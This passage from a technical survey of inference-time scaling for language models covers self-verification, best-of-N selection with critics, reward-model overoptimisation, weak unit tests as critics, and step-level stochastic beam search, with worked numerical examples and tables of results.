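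Their results in mathematics are more mixed than the paper's warnings about self-correction suggest. The model wrote a short program to solve each problem. When ChatGPT revised its programs without seeing their output, its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 72.5% to 77.0%, and seeing the output added only 1.2 points. The older text-davinci-003 lost 1.8 points on GSM8K but gained 20.3 on TabMWP, a set of problems about tables. Gains of that size may come partly from a better prompt. Huang and colleagues found that self-correction appeared to help on one constrained writing task, but made results worse once the first prompt described the task properly.

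### Failed revision and failed ranking

Both papers tested whether a model can improve an answer by rewriting it. Choosing among candidates is a different task, and a model that fails to improve answers can still choose among them reasonably well.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 960 right. When it reviews its answers, it flags 10% of the right ones (96) and 80% of the wrong ones (32), so it is fairly good at telling them apart. It then rewrites the flagged answers. If half of the rewrites in each group are correct, 48 right answers become wrong and 16 wrong answers become right. Accuracy falls from 96.0% to 92.8%, much like GPT-4's first drop in the table above.

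When the same examiner judges one right and one wrong candidate, it accepts the right one and rejects the wrong one 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time. In another 26% of cases it gives both the same verdict, and a coin toss gets half of those right, so it picks the right candidate 85% of the time overall. Revision went badly because nearly all the answers were right to begin with, so even a low rate of false objections did more harm than good.

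Huang and colleagues found that models judged their own answers too poorly for revision to improve accuracy, and concluded that models "cannot properly judge the correctness of their reasoning". But improving accuracy through revision is difficult when the first answer is already right 95% of the time, and the results do not show how well the same judgments would rank a set of correct and incorrect candidates.

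In one comparison, a majority vote among independent answers was more accurate than a debate among copies of the same model. Three copies of GPT-3.5 answered GSM8K questions, read each other's answers and answered again. After one round of debate, with six responses in all, accuracy was 83.2%, compared with 85.3% for a vote among six independent answers. After two rounds, with nine responses for each method, debate reached 83.0% and the vote 88.2%.

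*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (2024), by Stechly and colleagues, is also sceptical of self-verification. It uses Game of 24, where a standard mathematics program can check whether a proposed expression equals 24. The researchers test generation on the same 100 puzzles as earlier work, and separately test verification and critique on 1,000. Because the program's check is exact, they can tell whether a poor final result came from bad verdicts or bad rewriting.

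### Ten thousand checks per question

*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Eric Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) is the strongest reply to the sceptics. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked its own answers without revising them, and with no extra training or tools, but with far more checking than in the earlier experiments. The model wrote 200 candidates for each question and checked each one up to 50 times. In each check, it rewrote the candidate as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, looked for errors, and judged the candidate right or wrong. A candidate's score was the share of checks in which the model judged it right.

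If the leading candidates had scores within 0.05 of each other but different final answers, the model compared them two at a time. It found where the two solutions diverged and judged which was correct at that point. It repeated each comparison 100 times, and the candidate that won the most match-ups became the answer.

The table gives the number of questions answered correctly, with coverage in the last column.

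| Test | One answer | Majority vote | Scores only | Scores and comparisons | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15) | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 457 | 467 | 495 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 125 | 135 | 164 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 94 | 97 | 137 |

The most convincing result is on LiveBench Reasoning, a set of logic puzzles and spatial problems, where scores alone beat the vote by 19 questions. The AIME result is striking but rests on 15 questions and a single run. On MATH, scores alone did slightly worse than the vote, and the method beat the vote only with the help of direct comparisons. The top three candidates there averaged nearly 0.9, which left little room for the scores to distinguish them.

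Voting over more candidates would not have closed the gap. With 1,000 candidates, the vote got 3, 460, 120 and 73 questions right, almost the same as with 200. A vote picks the model's most common answer, and more samples only make it more certain which answer that is. On one AIME question, the vote picked the wrong answer, 1, because 124 of the 200 candidates gave it. Only one candidate gave the correct answer, 601, but it had the highest score, 0.98. The candidates that answered 1 scored 0.36, and the highest-scoring wrong answer got 0.76.

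Eric Zhao and colleagues found that selection got easier as the number of candidates grew, on questions that the vote got wrong but at least one candidate got right. This happened even though a larger pool has more wrong answers that could score well by accident. Their explanation is that a larger pool is also more likely to include a right answer with a clear and complete argument, which is easier to verify than one with gaps.

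The researchers say the method lifts Gemini 1.5 Pro above o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained for long reasoning, whose published results on the same tests were 7, 428, 131 and 95. This comparison is less reliable than the one with voting. When the researchers ran o1-preview themselves, it did much worse on AIME but got 77% on LiveBench Reasoning, more than the 69% that Gemini reached with all its checks.

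Checking 200 candidates 50 times each takes 10,000 checks. At about 13,000 tokens a check, this comes to 130 million tokens, or roughly $650 per question at the prices of the time. Discarding weak candidates after ten checks would cut the cost to about $200. Using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash as the critic would reduce it to $12, but the answers were less accurate. With Flash checking Pro's candidates, the system got 456 MATH questions right, four fewer than Pro's majority vote.

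### Stronger models as examiners

The same researchers collected cases that Gemini 1.5 Pro had difficulty verifying and gave them to other models. The models had to judge whether a single answer was correct in one test, and tell a correct answer from an incorrect one in the other.

| Model | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Right one chosen from two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 80% | 20% | 50% |
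| GPT-4o | 76.5% | 31.0% | 43.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 22.5% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.5% | 44.5% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 75.4% | 56.5% | 80% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 68.8% | 84.5% |

None of these models wrote the answers, so the test measures checking in general. The cases are also harder than usual, because a very thorough check had trouble with them. The first two models did little better than chance, but the two that reason at length before answering did far better. Eric Zhao and colleagues think ordinary further training could fix poor checking.

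All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current models can probably do better than the table suggests. QwQ-32B's success at checking its own solutions, described in the previous section, supports this. But better reasoning does not automatically make a model judge its own work fairly. The DeepSeekMath-V2 generator, for example, was at first too lenient towards its own proofs.

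## Choosing among complete answers by score

After a critic scores a set of finished candidates, best-of-N returns the one with the highest score and ignores the rest, even if several of them agree on a different answer. Two variants take that agreement into account.

A score-weighted vote adds up the scores of all the candidates that reach the same final answer, and returns the answer with the highest total:

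answer = the a that maximises Σᵢ C(x, yᵢ) · 1(aᵢ = a).

Uesato and colleagues chose answers this way, as did Luo and colleagues. The other variant keeps only the k highest-scoring candidates and takes an ordinary majority vote among them. This is the same as best-of-N when k = 1 and an ordinary majority vote over all candidates when k = N.

Suppose six solutions to the cookie problem give the answers 8, 6, 6, 24, 24 and 24, with scores of 0.96, 0.94, 0.80, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.08. (The right answer is 6.)

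| Rule | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Highest score is 0.96 | 8 |
| Majority vote | Three votes for 24, two for 6, one for 8 | 24 |
| Score-weighted vote | 1.74 for 6, 0.96 for 8, 0.73 for 24 | 6 |
| Vote among the top three | Two votes for 6, one for 8 | 6 |

Combining scores and votes works here because the critic's worst mistake, the score of 0.96, affects only one candidate. It fails when the right answer is very rare. In the AIME question from the previous section, only one of the 200 candidates was right. A weighted vote would have given the most common wrong answer about 45 times as much weight as the right one, but best-of-N selected the right answer.

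A weighted vote also needs scores with a meaningful zero. The two Bradley-Terry critics described earlier are identical except that the second one's scores are all 100 points higher. In a weighted vote over the three original cookie solutions, the right answer, 6, wins by 2.0 to −0.5 with the first critic's scores, but 24 wins by 199.5 to 102 with the second's. Neither variant works for essays, and a plain majority vote doesn't either.

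### Why selection levels off

Suppose 30% of a generator's candidates are right, and a critic that answers only yes or no accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 candidates, it accepts on average 27 right ones and 14 wrong ones, so a randomly chosen accepted candidate has a 27/41, or about 66%, chance of being right. Generating more candidates doesn't change this figure, because it adds right and wrong acceptances in the same proportion.

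The table assumes that the system picks at random from all the candidates if the critic accepts none of them.

| Candidates | Coverage | Accuracy of the selected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 4 | 76.0% | 58.5% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 65.8% |
| 100 | 100.0% | 65.9% |

The first few candidates help because they make it likely that the critic accepts at least one. Adding more keeps raising coverage towards 100%, but accuracy stops rising.

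This calculation depends on three assumptions. The first is that the candidates, and the critic's mistakes about them, are independent of each other. If they were, a vote among the accepted candidates from a pool of 100 would be right about 98% of the time, even if every wrong candidate gave the same answer. Accepted right candidates would outnumber accepted wrong ones 27 to 14 on average. But a critic that accepts one faulty argument will probably accept others like it, so in practice a vote would help less.

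The second assumption is that all problems are equally hard. Suppose instead the generator is right 55% of the time on half of the problems and 5% on the other half, which still averages 30%. An accepted candidate is then right 85% of the time on the easier problems and 19% on the harder ones, so accuracy levels off at 52% instead of 66%. Coverage with 16 candidates drops to 78%.

The third is that the critic gives no graded scores. With graded scores, the winning score rises as the pool grows, so accuracy in a large pool depends on how many of the highest-scoring candidates are right. If 30% of candidates are right, and the critic gives its top score to 10% of those and 1% of the wrong ones, then 30 right candidates get that score for every 7 wrong ones, and accuracy levels off at 81%. If only right candidates got the top scores, accuracy would eventually reach 100%. The top scores can also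 go only to wrong candidates, in which case a larger pool eventually gives worse answers.

### When more candidates make the answer worse

Cobbe and colleagues found that the accuracy of the answers chosen by their 6B critic rose with the number of candidates per problem up to about 400, then began to fall. They suggest that the risk of finding wrong solutions that the critic scores highly eventually outweighed the benefit of a larger search.

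A small change to the example above produces the same pattern. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is wrong but scores higher than any other kind of candidate. With 16 candidates this hardly matters, and accuracy is 65.0%. Accuracy falls to 59.7% with 100 candidates and 24.3% with 1,000, because a pool of 1,000 contains at least one of these wrong candidates 63% of the time. Coverage is still practically 100%.

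Such rare mistakes are also hard to train away. The critic learned from 100 solutions per problem, and a mistake that occurs once in 1,000 solutions would be missing from the training data for about nine problems in ten.

Letting several top-ranked candidates vote offers some protection against a single misleading solution deciding the answer. Cobbe and colleagues got the best results with 100 candidates when only the top 3 to 5 voted, and with 3,200 candidates when about the top 30 voted. The best share of candidates to include in the vote thus fell from 3–5% to about 1% as the pool grew.

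Measuring this decline precisely requires knowing the true quality of each selected answer, and human ratings are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers to ordinary instructions. The researchers trained smaller critics, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the results of these comparisons, then used them to select among answers written by a generator with 1.2 billion parameters.

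As N increased, the small critics' scores for the selected answers kept rising, but the gold scores rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation, and connect it to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They found that the gain in gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far selection has changed the generator's output (the exact definition follows below) and α and β depend on the critic. The gain is highest at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. The researchers chose this formula using experiments with up to 1,000 candidates, and then tested it with up to 60,000.

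Training critics on more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, but critics trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger generator did not make overoptimisation worse. A 6B generator gained less from selection than the 1.2B one, since its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same d.

Random noise in the scores would not by itself explain the fall. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves. Then

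expected quality above average = score above average × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better than average. The score exaggerates the improvement, but answers with higher scores are still better on average, so choosing the top score does no harm. Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall must come from errors that break these assumptions or from some other effect. The misleading solutions in the example break the assumptions because they are concentrated among the very highest scores.

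### How far best-of-N changes the output

The d in Gao's formula is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the generator writes answer y with probability p(y), and the system returns it with probability q(y) after selection, then

KL = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)],

where the sum covers all possible answers and the logarithm is natural. It is 0 if selection changes nothing. For best-of-N, Gao and colleagues used the formula

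KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

Let u be the share of the generator's answers that score no higher than a given one. For a single random candidate, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For the best of N candidates, u has probability density N·uᴺ⁻¹, so selection multiplies the probability of an answer by that amount. The KL divergence is the average of the log of this factor, log N + (N − 1) log u, over the selected answers. Since log u averages −1/N, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N.

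The result is 1.84 for 16 candidates, 3.62 for 100, 5.91 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. It grows slowly with the number of candidates, so overoptimisation also sets in slowly. With hypothetical values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain in gold score would peak at 1.00 with about 150 candidates, then fall to 0.95 with 1,000 and 0.66 with 60,000.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which several papers including Gao's treat as exact, is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. In their example, a generator writes 0 or 1 with equal probability and the critic prefers 1. Best-of-16 returns 1 almost every time, so the KL divergence is about log 2, or 0.69. The formula gives 1.84, and its value keeps growing with N even though the output can hardly change any further.

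The formula is inaccurate when the same answer appears more than once in the pool. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ. For 100 candidates and a δ of one in a million, the error is less than 0.02. Long solutions rarely repeat word for word, so the formula is probably close for them, but it can be far off for short answers.

Beirami and colleagues also show that best-of-N beats a single fresh sample at most N/(N + 1) of the time, as judged by the critic's own scores. The fresh sample is just one more candidate, and if there are no ties it has a 1 in N + 1 chance of being the best. The win rate is therefore up to 80% with four candidates and up to 99% with 100, so enlarging an already large pool adds little even by the critic's own scores.

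*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) adds the amount of training data to this picture. It finds that performance grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons in the critic's training data and K is the KL divergence that selection or further training is allowed to use. Once K is the larger of the two, only more data helps. But if data is the limit, doubling the performance means multiplying log M by four, which takes M from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000⁴, or a trillion. In experiments with a 70B gold model and critics of 0.6B to 4B parameters, the law accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

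### When wrong answers pass the test

Programmers often use a set of tests, rather than a language model, as a yes-or-no critic, and keep generating programs until one passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first released as *Inference Scaling fLaws*), studied what happens when the tests miss some mistakes. With each model, they generated at least 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. HumanEval's original tests served as the critic, and the much larger set of tests in HumanEval+ determined which programs were really correct.

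One program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list also turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests didn't catch the error because they contained only whole numbers. A program like this is a false positive, and generating more programs doesn't make the tests better at detecting it.

Weaker models produced false positives more often. For several of them, a program that passed the original tests was less likely to be correct than a single untested program from GPT-4o. These models could not match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy with any number of attempts, since even unlimited attempts only guarantee a program that passes the tests.

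The researchers then counted each correct program as a gain of 1 and each false positive as a loss of c, with no gain or loss if nothing passed. A passing program that is correct with probability q has an expected value of q − c(1 − q), so it is worth using only if

q > c / (1 + c).

With c = 4, a passing program has to be correct more than 80% of the time. At that value of c, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models compared, even when computation was assumed to be free.

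The number of attempts matters because tasks differ in difficulty, even though every attempt at a given task has the same chance of being a false positive. Easy tasks mostly pass within a few attempts, so later passes come mostly from hard tasks, where false positives are more common.

The earlier example with two kinds of problem shows how large this effect can be. Of the candidates accepted on the first attempt, 34% are wrong. If the system keeps trying until it has an accepted candidate for every problem, 48% of the accepted candidates are wrong. With c = 4, an accepted candidate is worth +0.23 on average on an easier problem and −3.04 on a harder one, and stopping early mostly avoids accepting candidates on the harder problems.

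The false positives increased sharply for Llama-3.1-70B but much more gradually for the Code Llama models, which could therefore benefit from more attempts when errors did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also tested only accepting or rejecting programs, not ranking them. The false positives followed instructions on naming and comments less well than correct programs did, so a critic with graded scores could still rank a correct program above a false positive that passes the same tests.

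### A more cautious selection rule

Audrey Huang, Adam Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse how much harm an imperfect critic can do and propose a rule that limits it. They measure the critic's error by ε², the average squared difference between its scores and the true quality of the generator's answers. Leaving out constant factors, and with scores between 0 and 1, the expected shortfall of best-of-N compared with a target way of answering is at most

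C · log(1/ε) / N + √N · ε.

C reflects how rare good answers are. If the target is a single answer that the generator writes with probability p, then C = 1/p. The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows, because a larger pool gives the critic more chances to make a serious mistake.

The factor of √N is there because all the error can fall on a few answers. Suppose the critic is perfect except on one answer in 1,000, which is worthless but gets a score of 1. The critic's average squared error is only 0.001, so it would look excellent in most tests. But with N = 1,000, √N · ε equals 1, the largest possible shortfall, and best-of-N selects one of these worthless answers most of the time.

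Even with the best choice of N, the shortfall of best-of-N can be proportional to ε^(2/3), while the shortfall of the best possible rule is proportional to ε. For ε = 0.001, these shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001, again ignoring constants. But best-of-N comes close to the best possible result if N is well chosen and no answer that the system should give is too rare in the generator's output.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, has a caution setting β as well as N. It works as follows:

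1. Generate N candidates and score them.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of max(0, score − λ) equals β.
3. Generate new candidates one at a time, and accept each with probability (score − λ)/(1 − λ), or never if its score is below λ.
4. Return the first accepted candidate. If none of N new candidates is accepted, return one more without checking it.

With the six cookie scores at the start of this section and β = 0.2, the threshold is 0.5. The system would then have a 92% chance of accepting a new candidate that scored 0.96, and a 60% chance of accepting one that scored 0.80.

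This rule can make an answer at most (1 − λ)/β times as likely as in the generator's own output, which here is 2.5 times. If the generator writes a misleading solution once in 1,000 tries, the rule would return one at most once in 400, however large N is, while best-of-1,000 would return one 63% of the time.

The same limit applies to rare correct answers. With these settings, the rule would return the correct AIME answer that appeared once in 200 candidates at most one time in 80. A smaller β raises the limit but gives less protection, and as β approaches zero the rule behaves more like best-of-N. To choose β well, a developer therefore needs to know roughly how reliable the critic is.

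On GSM8K with the OASST reward model, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, but the new rule's accuracy did not fall. Audrey Huang and colleagues argue that this makes the new rule easier to tune, because a developer can set N as high as the budget allows and adjust only β.

### Selection without scores on ARC-AGI-2

Some recent systems have the critic compare candidates directly instead of scoring each one. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes one such system in detail. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The solver gets two guesses.

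Land's system generates up to 29 candidates per puzzle with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some candidates come from a text version of the grids, some from an image, and some from a program the model writes. The system stops after the first eight if they mostly agree. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then judge the candidates. Each reads all the candidates' reasoning in one long prompt and returns two grids, in order of preference, with an explanation.

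Each judge names a first and second choice instead of giving scalar scores. The system gives 2 points to the first choice and 1 point to the second, then submits the two grids with the most points. A grid can get up to 6 points, but its total shows only how much the judges favoured it over the others, not how likely it is to be right, so the best of 29 wrong answers could get all 6. Liu and colleagues distinguish critics that score one answer at a time from critics that compare two, and Land's judges extend the second approach to the whole pool.

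On the 167 test grids of the public evaluation set, the results were as follows:

| | Grids | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one candidate right | 144 | 86.2% |
| Solved by the system | 128 | 76.6% |
| Solved by the judges' choice among candidates | 127 | 76.0% |
| Solved by majority vote | 120 | 71.9% |

The judges could also submit a grid that no candidate had produced, which accounts for the one extra solution. When choosing among the candidates, they solved 7 more grids than the vote did and missed 17 for which a correct candidate existed. Judging made up 13% of the total cost.

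In all 7 cases, the right answer was not the most common one. On one puzzle, 12 candidates gave the same wrong grid, 8 gave another wrong grid, and only one was right. A judge identified that the candidates differed mainly in what happens at the edge of the grid, and used its two guesses to cover both possibilities. A rule based only on separate scores could not have coordinated its guesses this way.

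But the judges also dismissed some correct minority answers. The examples in one puzzle showed water flowing downwards, and the test grid added walls that blocked it. Most candidates ignored the walls, and a judge discarded as outliers the few that accounted for them.

Land tried a judge that scored the logic of each candidate's reasoning, but dropped the judge because a rule can fit all the examples and still be wrong for the test grid. He did not compare the final system with best-of-N using a trained critic, so the results don't show whether comparing candidates together works better than scoring them separately. The figures come from a single run on puzzles he also used to tune the system. On a separate set of hidden puzzles, the system solved 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle, the highest verified score when the ARC Prize organisation announced the results in February 2026.

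## Stochastic beam search over reasoning steps

Beam search, unlike best-of-N, uses scores before the solutions are finished. It extends several partial solutions in parallel, compares them after each step, and drops the weakest to avoid using more compute on them.

### Beam search on tokens

Beam search dates from the 1970s and ordinarily works on tokens. It keeps the k most probable partial texts, called the beam. In each round it extends each one with every possible next token, computes the probability of each longer text, and keeps the k most probable. With k = 1, this is greedy decoding.

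A wider beam can find a text that greedy decoding misses. Suppose a model gives the first word "The" a probability of 0.6 and "Each" a probability of 0.4. The most likely second word has a probability of 0.5 after "The" and 0.9 after "Each". Greedy decoding starts with "The" and produces a text with a probability of 0.30. With k = 2, the program keeps both first words and finds the text that starts with "Each", which has a probability of 0.36.

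*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) points out that a text has to stay competitive at every length to survive. Once the program drops a partial text, it can't get it back. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that the search can therefore lose the best answer when it ranks partial texts by probability alone. In one constructed case, a beam of width 1 loses the best answer at least three times in four, however many samples the program draws. This can happen when the best answer looks less probable than its rivals at the start.

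Probable text also isn't always good. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), developers have largely abandoned token-level beam search for conversation and creative writing, where it performs poorly and reduces variety.

### Whole steps as the unit

For reasoning problems, researchers apply the same procedure to whole steps. One reason, given by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *Deductive Beam Search*, is that a critic can judge whether a complete step follows from the earlier reasoning, but this is hard to judge for a single token. Branching in the middle of a step also adds little variety. In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026), continuations that started at random points inside a step resembled each other much more than those that started at step boundaries.

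A program can list every possible next token but not every possible next sentence, so step-level search has the generator sample n next steps for each of the k partial solutions. The program then keeps k of the resulting nk candidates.

If the program always keeps the k highest-scoring candidates, it may keep k slightly different wordings of the same solution. This hardly matters when the system returns a single candidate's answer, but it matters a good deal when the system takes a vote among the candidates, because near-copies tend to contain the same mistakes. One way to keep more variety is to choose candidates at random, with better odds for higher scores.

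### Random draws without repeats

*Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019) introduced stochastic beam search for a related problem, sampling k different texts from a language model. Ordinary sampling often produces duplicates, especially in translation, where a sentence may have only a few good translations.

Their method adds random noise to log-probabilities. For each option i with probability pᵢ, the program draws a random number Uᵢ between 0 and 1 and computes

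Gᵢ = log pᵢ − log(−log Uᵢ).

The second term is Gumbel noise, which gives option i the highest G with probability exactly pᵢ. Taking the k highest values is equivalent to drawing one option, removing it, rescaling the remaining probabilities and drawing again until k have been drawn. The table shows one such draw.

| Option | p | log p | U | Noise | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.3 | −0.19 | −0.88 |
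| B | 0.3 | −1.20 | 0.8 | 1.50 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.2 | −1.61 | 0.5 | 0.37 | −1.24 |

With k = 2, the program keeps B and A. The chance of drawing B first and A second is 0.3 × 0.5/0.7, or 21%.

A language model can write far too many texts for a program to add noise to each one, so Kool and colleagues assign noisy scores to partial texts instead. They define a partial text's noisy score as the highest G among all its possible completions. This score also follows a Gumbel distribution, centred on the log-probability of the partial text, so the program can draw it without listing the completions. When the program extends the text, it draws noisy scores for the continuations so that the highest equals the parent's score, which means one continuation keeps any advantage the parent gained from the noise.

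Kool and colleagues compare this with a simpler method they call naive, which draws k survivors afresh in every round. An improbable partial text must then survive a new random draw each time. If it has a one in five chance of surviving each round, its chance of surviving five rounds is one in 3,125, which may be far less than the probability the model gives that text.

They tested their method by translating 3,003 sentences from English into French. At the same level of variety, its translations overlapped more with the reference translations than those from an earlier method for producing varied output did. But the method has no critic, so it samples according to the generator's probabilities whether or not those favor correct outputs.

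### Adding the model's own judgment

Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*, combined random selection with scores for correctness. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) lists their method and Kool's under the same heading, but Xie and colleagues draw new survivors in every round, as in the method that Kool and colleagues call naive. Each round goes as follows:

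1. The generator writes n possible next steps for each of the k partial solutions.
2. The same model answers a multiple-choice question about each new step: is it (A) correct or (B) incorrect? The probability of A is C, the model's confidence that the step is correct. This applies the P(True) method of Kadavath and colleagues to single steps.
3. The program also reads P, the probability that the generator gave to the text of the step. It multiplies the partial solution's running score by P^λ C^(1−λ), where λ sets the balance between the two.
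4. The program draws k different survivors, with probabilities proportional to exp(score/τ). The temperature τ controls how random the draw is.
5. It multiplies τ by a constant α, at most 1, and starts the next round.

The score of a solution with t steps is thus

score = ∏ᵢ P(sᵢ)^λ C(sᵢ)^(1−λ), for i from 1 to t.

Xie and colleagues set λ to 0.5, which makes each factor the square root of P × C.

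The multiple-choice question comes after a few solved examples. In one, CDs cost $7 each, shipping costs $4 per order and the bill is $60. The example marks the step "7 + 4 = 11 dollars" per CD as incorrect, because shipping applies once per order. Several examples mark a later step as correct if it follows from an earlier wrong one. This is a reason to use a running product, since the low score for the original mistake then keeps lowering the solution's overall score.

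### One round by hand

Suppose k = 2 and n = 2. In the cookie problem, the first partial solution has reached 96 cookies in two steps and has a running score of 0.75. The second has noted that a dozen is 12 and that each batch has 24 cookies, and its running score is 0.60. All the values are hypothetical.

| Partial solution | Next step | P | C | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 96 ÷ 16 = 6 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.6 |
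| Second | 4 × 24 = 96 cookies | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.5 |
| First | 96 ÷ 4 = 24 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.3 |
| Second | One batch each, so 24 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.1 |

The generator assigns a slightly higher probability to the faulty division than to the correct one (0.80 against 0.70). A search guided by P alone would rank the faulty division higher, but its low C reduces its score to 0.3.

The next table shows each candidate's chance of coming first in the draw, and its chance of being one of the two survivors.

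| Score | First, τ = 0.1 | Survives, τ = 0.1 | First, τ = 1 | Survives, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 98% | 0.31 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 88% | 0.28 | 55% |
| 0.3 | 0.035 | 13% | 0.23 | 47% |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 2% | 0.19 | 40% |

At τ = 0.1, the program nearly always keeps the two good candidates. At τ = 1, even the worst candidate has a 40% chance of being kept, so the scores do little to guide the search. As τ falls toward 0, the method approaches ordinary beam search, which always keeps the top two.

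Shrinking τ makes the later draws less random, which Xie and colleagues do to stop random choices from accumulating errors over a long solution. It also helps because the odds between two candidates depend on the difference between their scores, which tends to narrow as each step multiplies the scores by numbers below 1. Suppose two candidates score 0.6 and 0.5, and each goes through four more steps that multiply its score by 0.7. The scores fall to 0.144 and 0.120. With τ fixed at 0.5, the odds in favour of the better one fall from 1.22 to 1.05, so the two are almost equally likely to be drawn. If τ starts at 0.5 and halves after each step, the odds rise to 2.16.

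The main experiments used k = 5, n = 16 and at most 16 steps. For the random draws, α was 0.5, and τ started at 0.5 for solutions written as programs and 0.2 for solutions in prose.

The draw covers only the 80 sampled candidates, not every step the generator could have written. Xie and colleagues prove that this changes a candidate's probability by no more than about r²/M, where M is the number of candidates and r is the ratio between the largest and smallest values of exp(score/τ). This bound is weak at their settings. If scores range from 0 to 1 and τ is 0.5, the bound is 0.68. One round later, with τ at 0.25, it is far above 1 and therefore doesn't limit the change in probability at all.

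### Accuracy and cost on GSM8K

The main experiments used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code. For mathematics problems, it wrote its solutions as short Python programs, with each line as a step, and a computer ran them. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and the number of tokens per problem. The token count for the search includes the tokens the model read while judging steps.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens |
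|---|---|---|
| One program | 72.0% | 0.3k |
| Beam search, one solution | 80.2% | 27.7k |
| Majority vote | 80.4% | 7.4k |
| Stochastic beam search with a vote | 85.5% | 550k |

The search improved a single solution by 8.2 points, but it used about 92 times as many tokens. Majority voting reached almost the same accuracy for roughly a quarter of the search's cost. The version that combined search and voting gained another 5.1 points over the plain vote and used 74 times as many tokens. (The paper's abstract gives this gain as 6.34%, which is relative to the vote's accuracy.)

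Xie and colleagues set τ to 0 for single solutions, so the 80.2% result involved no randomness, and only the last row of the table is a test of stochastic beam search. They found that more randomness generally made a single solution worse but helped when several solutions voted.

With k = 5 and n = 16, each round can produce 80 new steps, and the model has to evaluate every one. An eight-step solution can therefore require 640 proposed steps and 640 evaluations.

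Because search and voting used different numbers of tokens, the comparison doesn't show whether a developer should use tokens for search or for more votes. Xie and colleagues addressed this with Llama-2-13B, a smaller open model, by cutting n to 2 so that search used slightly fewer tokens than the vote or about the same number.

| Test | Majority vote | Search with a vote | Tokens, vote | Tokens, search |
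|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 41.8% | 46.1% | 13.9k | 12.6k |
| TabMWP | 43.7% | 49.6% | 1.9k | 1.2k |
| SVAMP | 71.2% | 74.6% | 5.9k | 5.0k |
| ASDiv | 66.2% | 67.7% | 2.7k | 2.5k |
| AQuA | 30.7% | 31.5% | 6.6k | 6.0k |
| StrategyQA | 71.0% | 70.6% | 2.7k | 2.6k |
| CommonsenseQA | 74.4% | 74.0% | 1.2k | 1.2k |

This is the best evidence for the method. The search did better on all five mathematics tests, though only slightly on AQuA, and gained nothing on the two commonsense tests. With Codex, the search had raised accuracy on StrategyQA from 73.2% to 77.2%, but the baseline was a single solution that used about 1/190 as many tokens.

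Xie and colleagues suggest that commonsense solutions have too few steps for errors to accumulate, so checking each step helps less. The scores were also worse at separating right from wrong solutions on commonsense questions, where the two distributions were almost the same, than on arithmetic problems, where they clearly differed.

The gains were larger on longer solutions. On GSM8K, the search gained 5.5 points on problems with the shortest solutions, 7.8 on the middle group and 9.8 on problems that took nine or more steps. But the baseline also made more mistakes on longer problems, and the search removed 39%, 31% and 36% of them, with no clear trend. The StrategyQA results better support the idea that the search helps more on longer solutions, since it removed about 2% of the errors in the two shorter groups and 11% in the longest.

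### What each signal contributed

To see whether the search needed both signals, Xie and colleagues ran it on GSM8K with only one of them.

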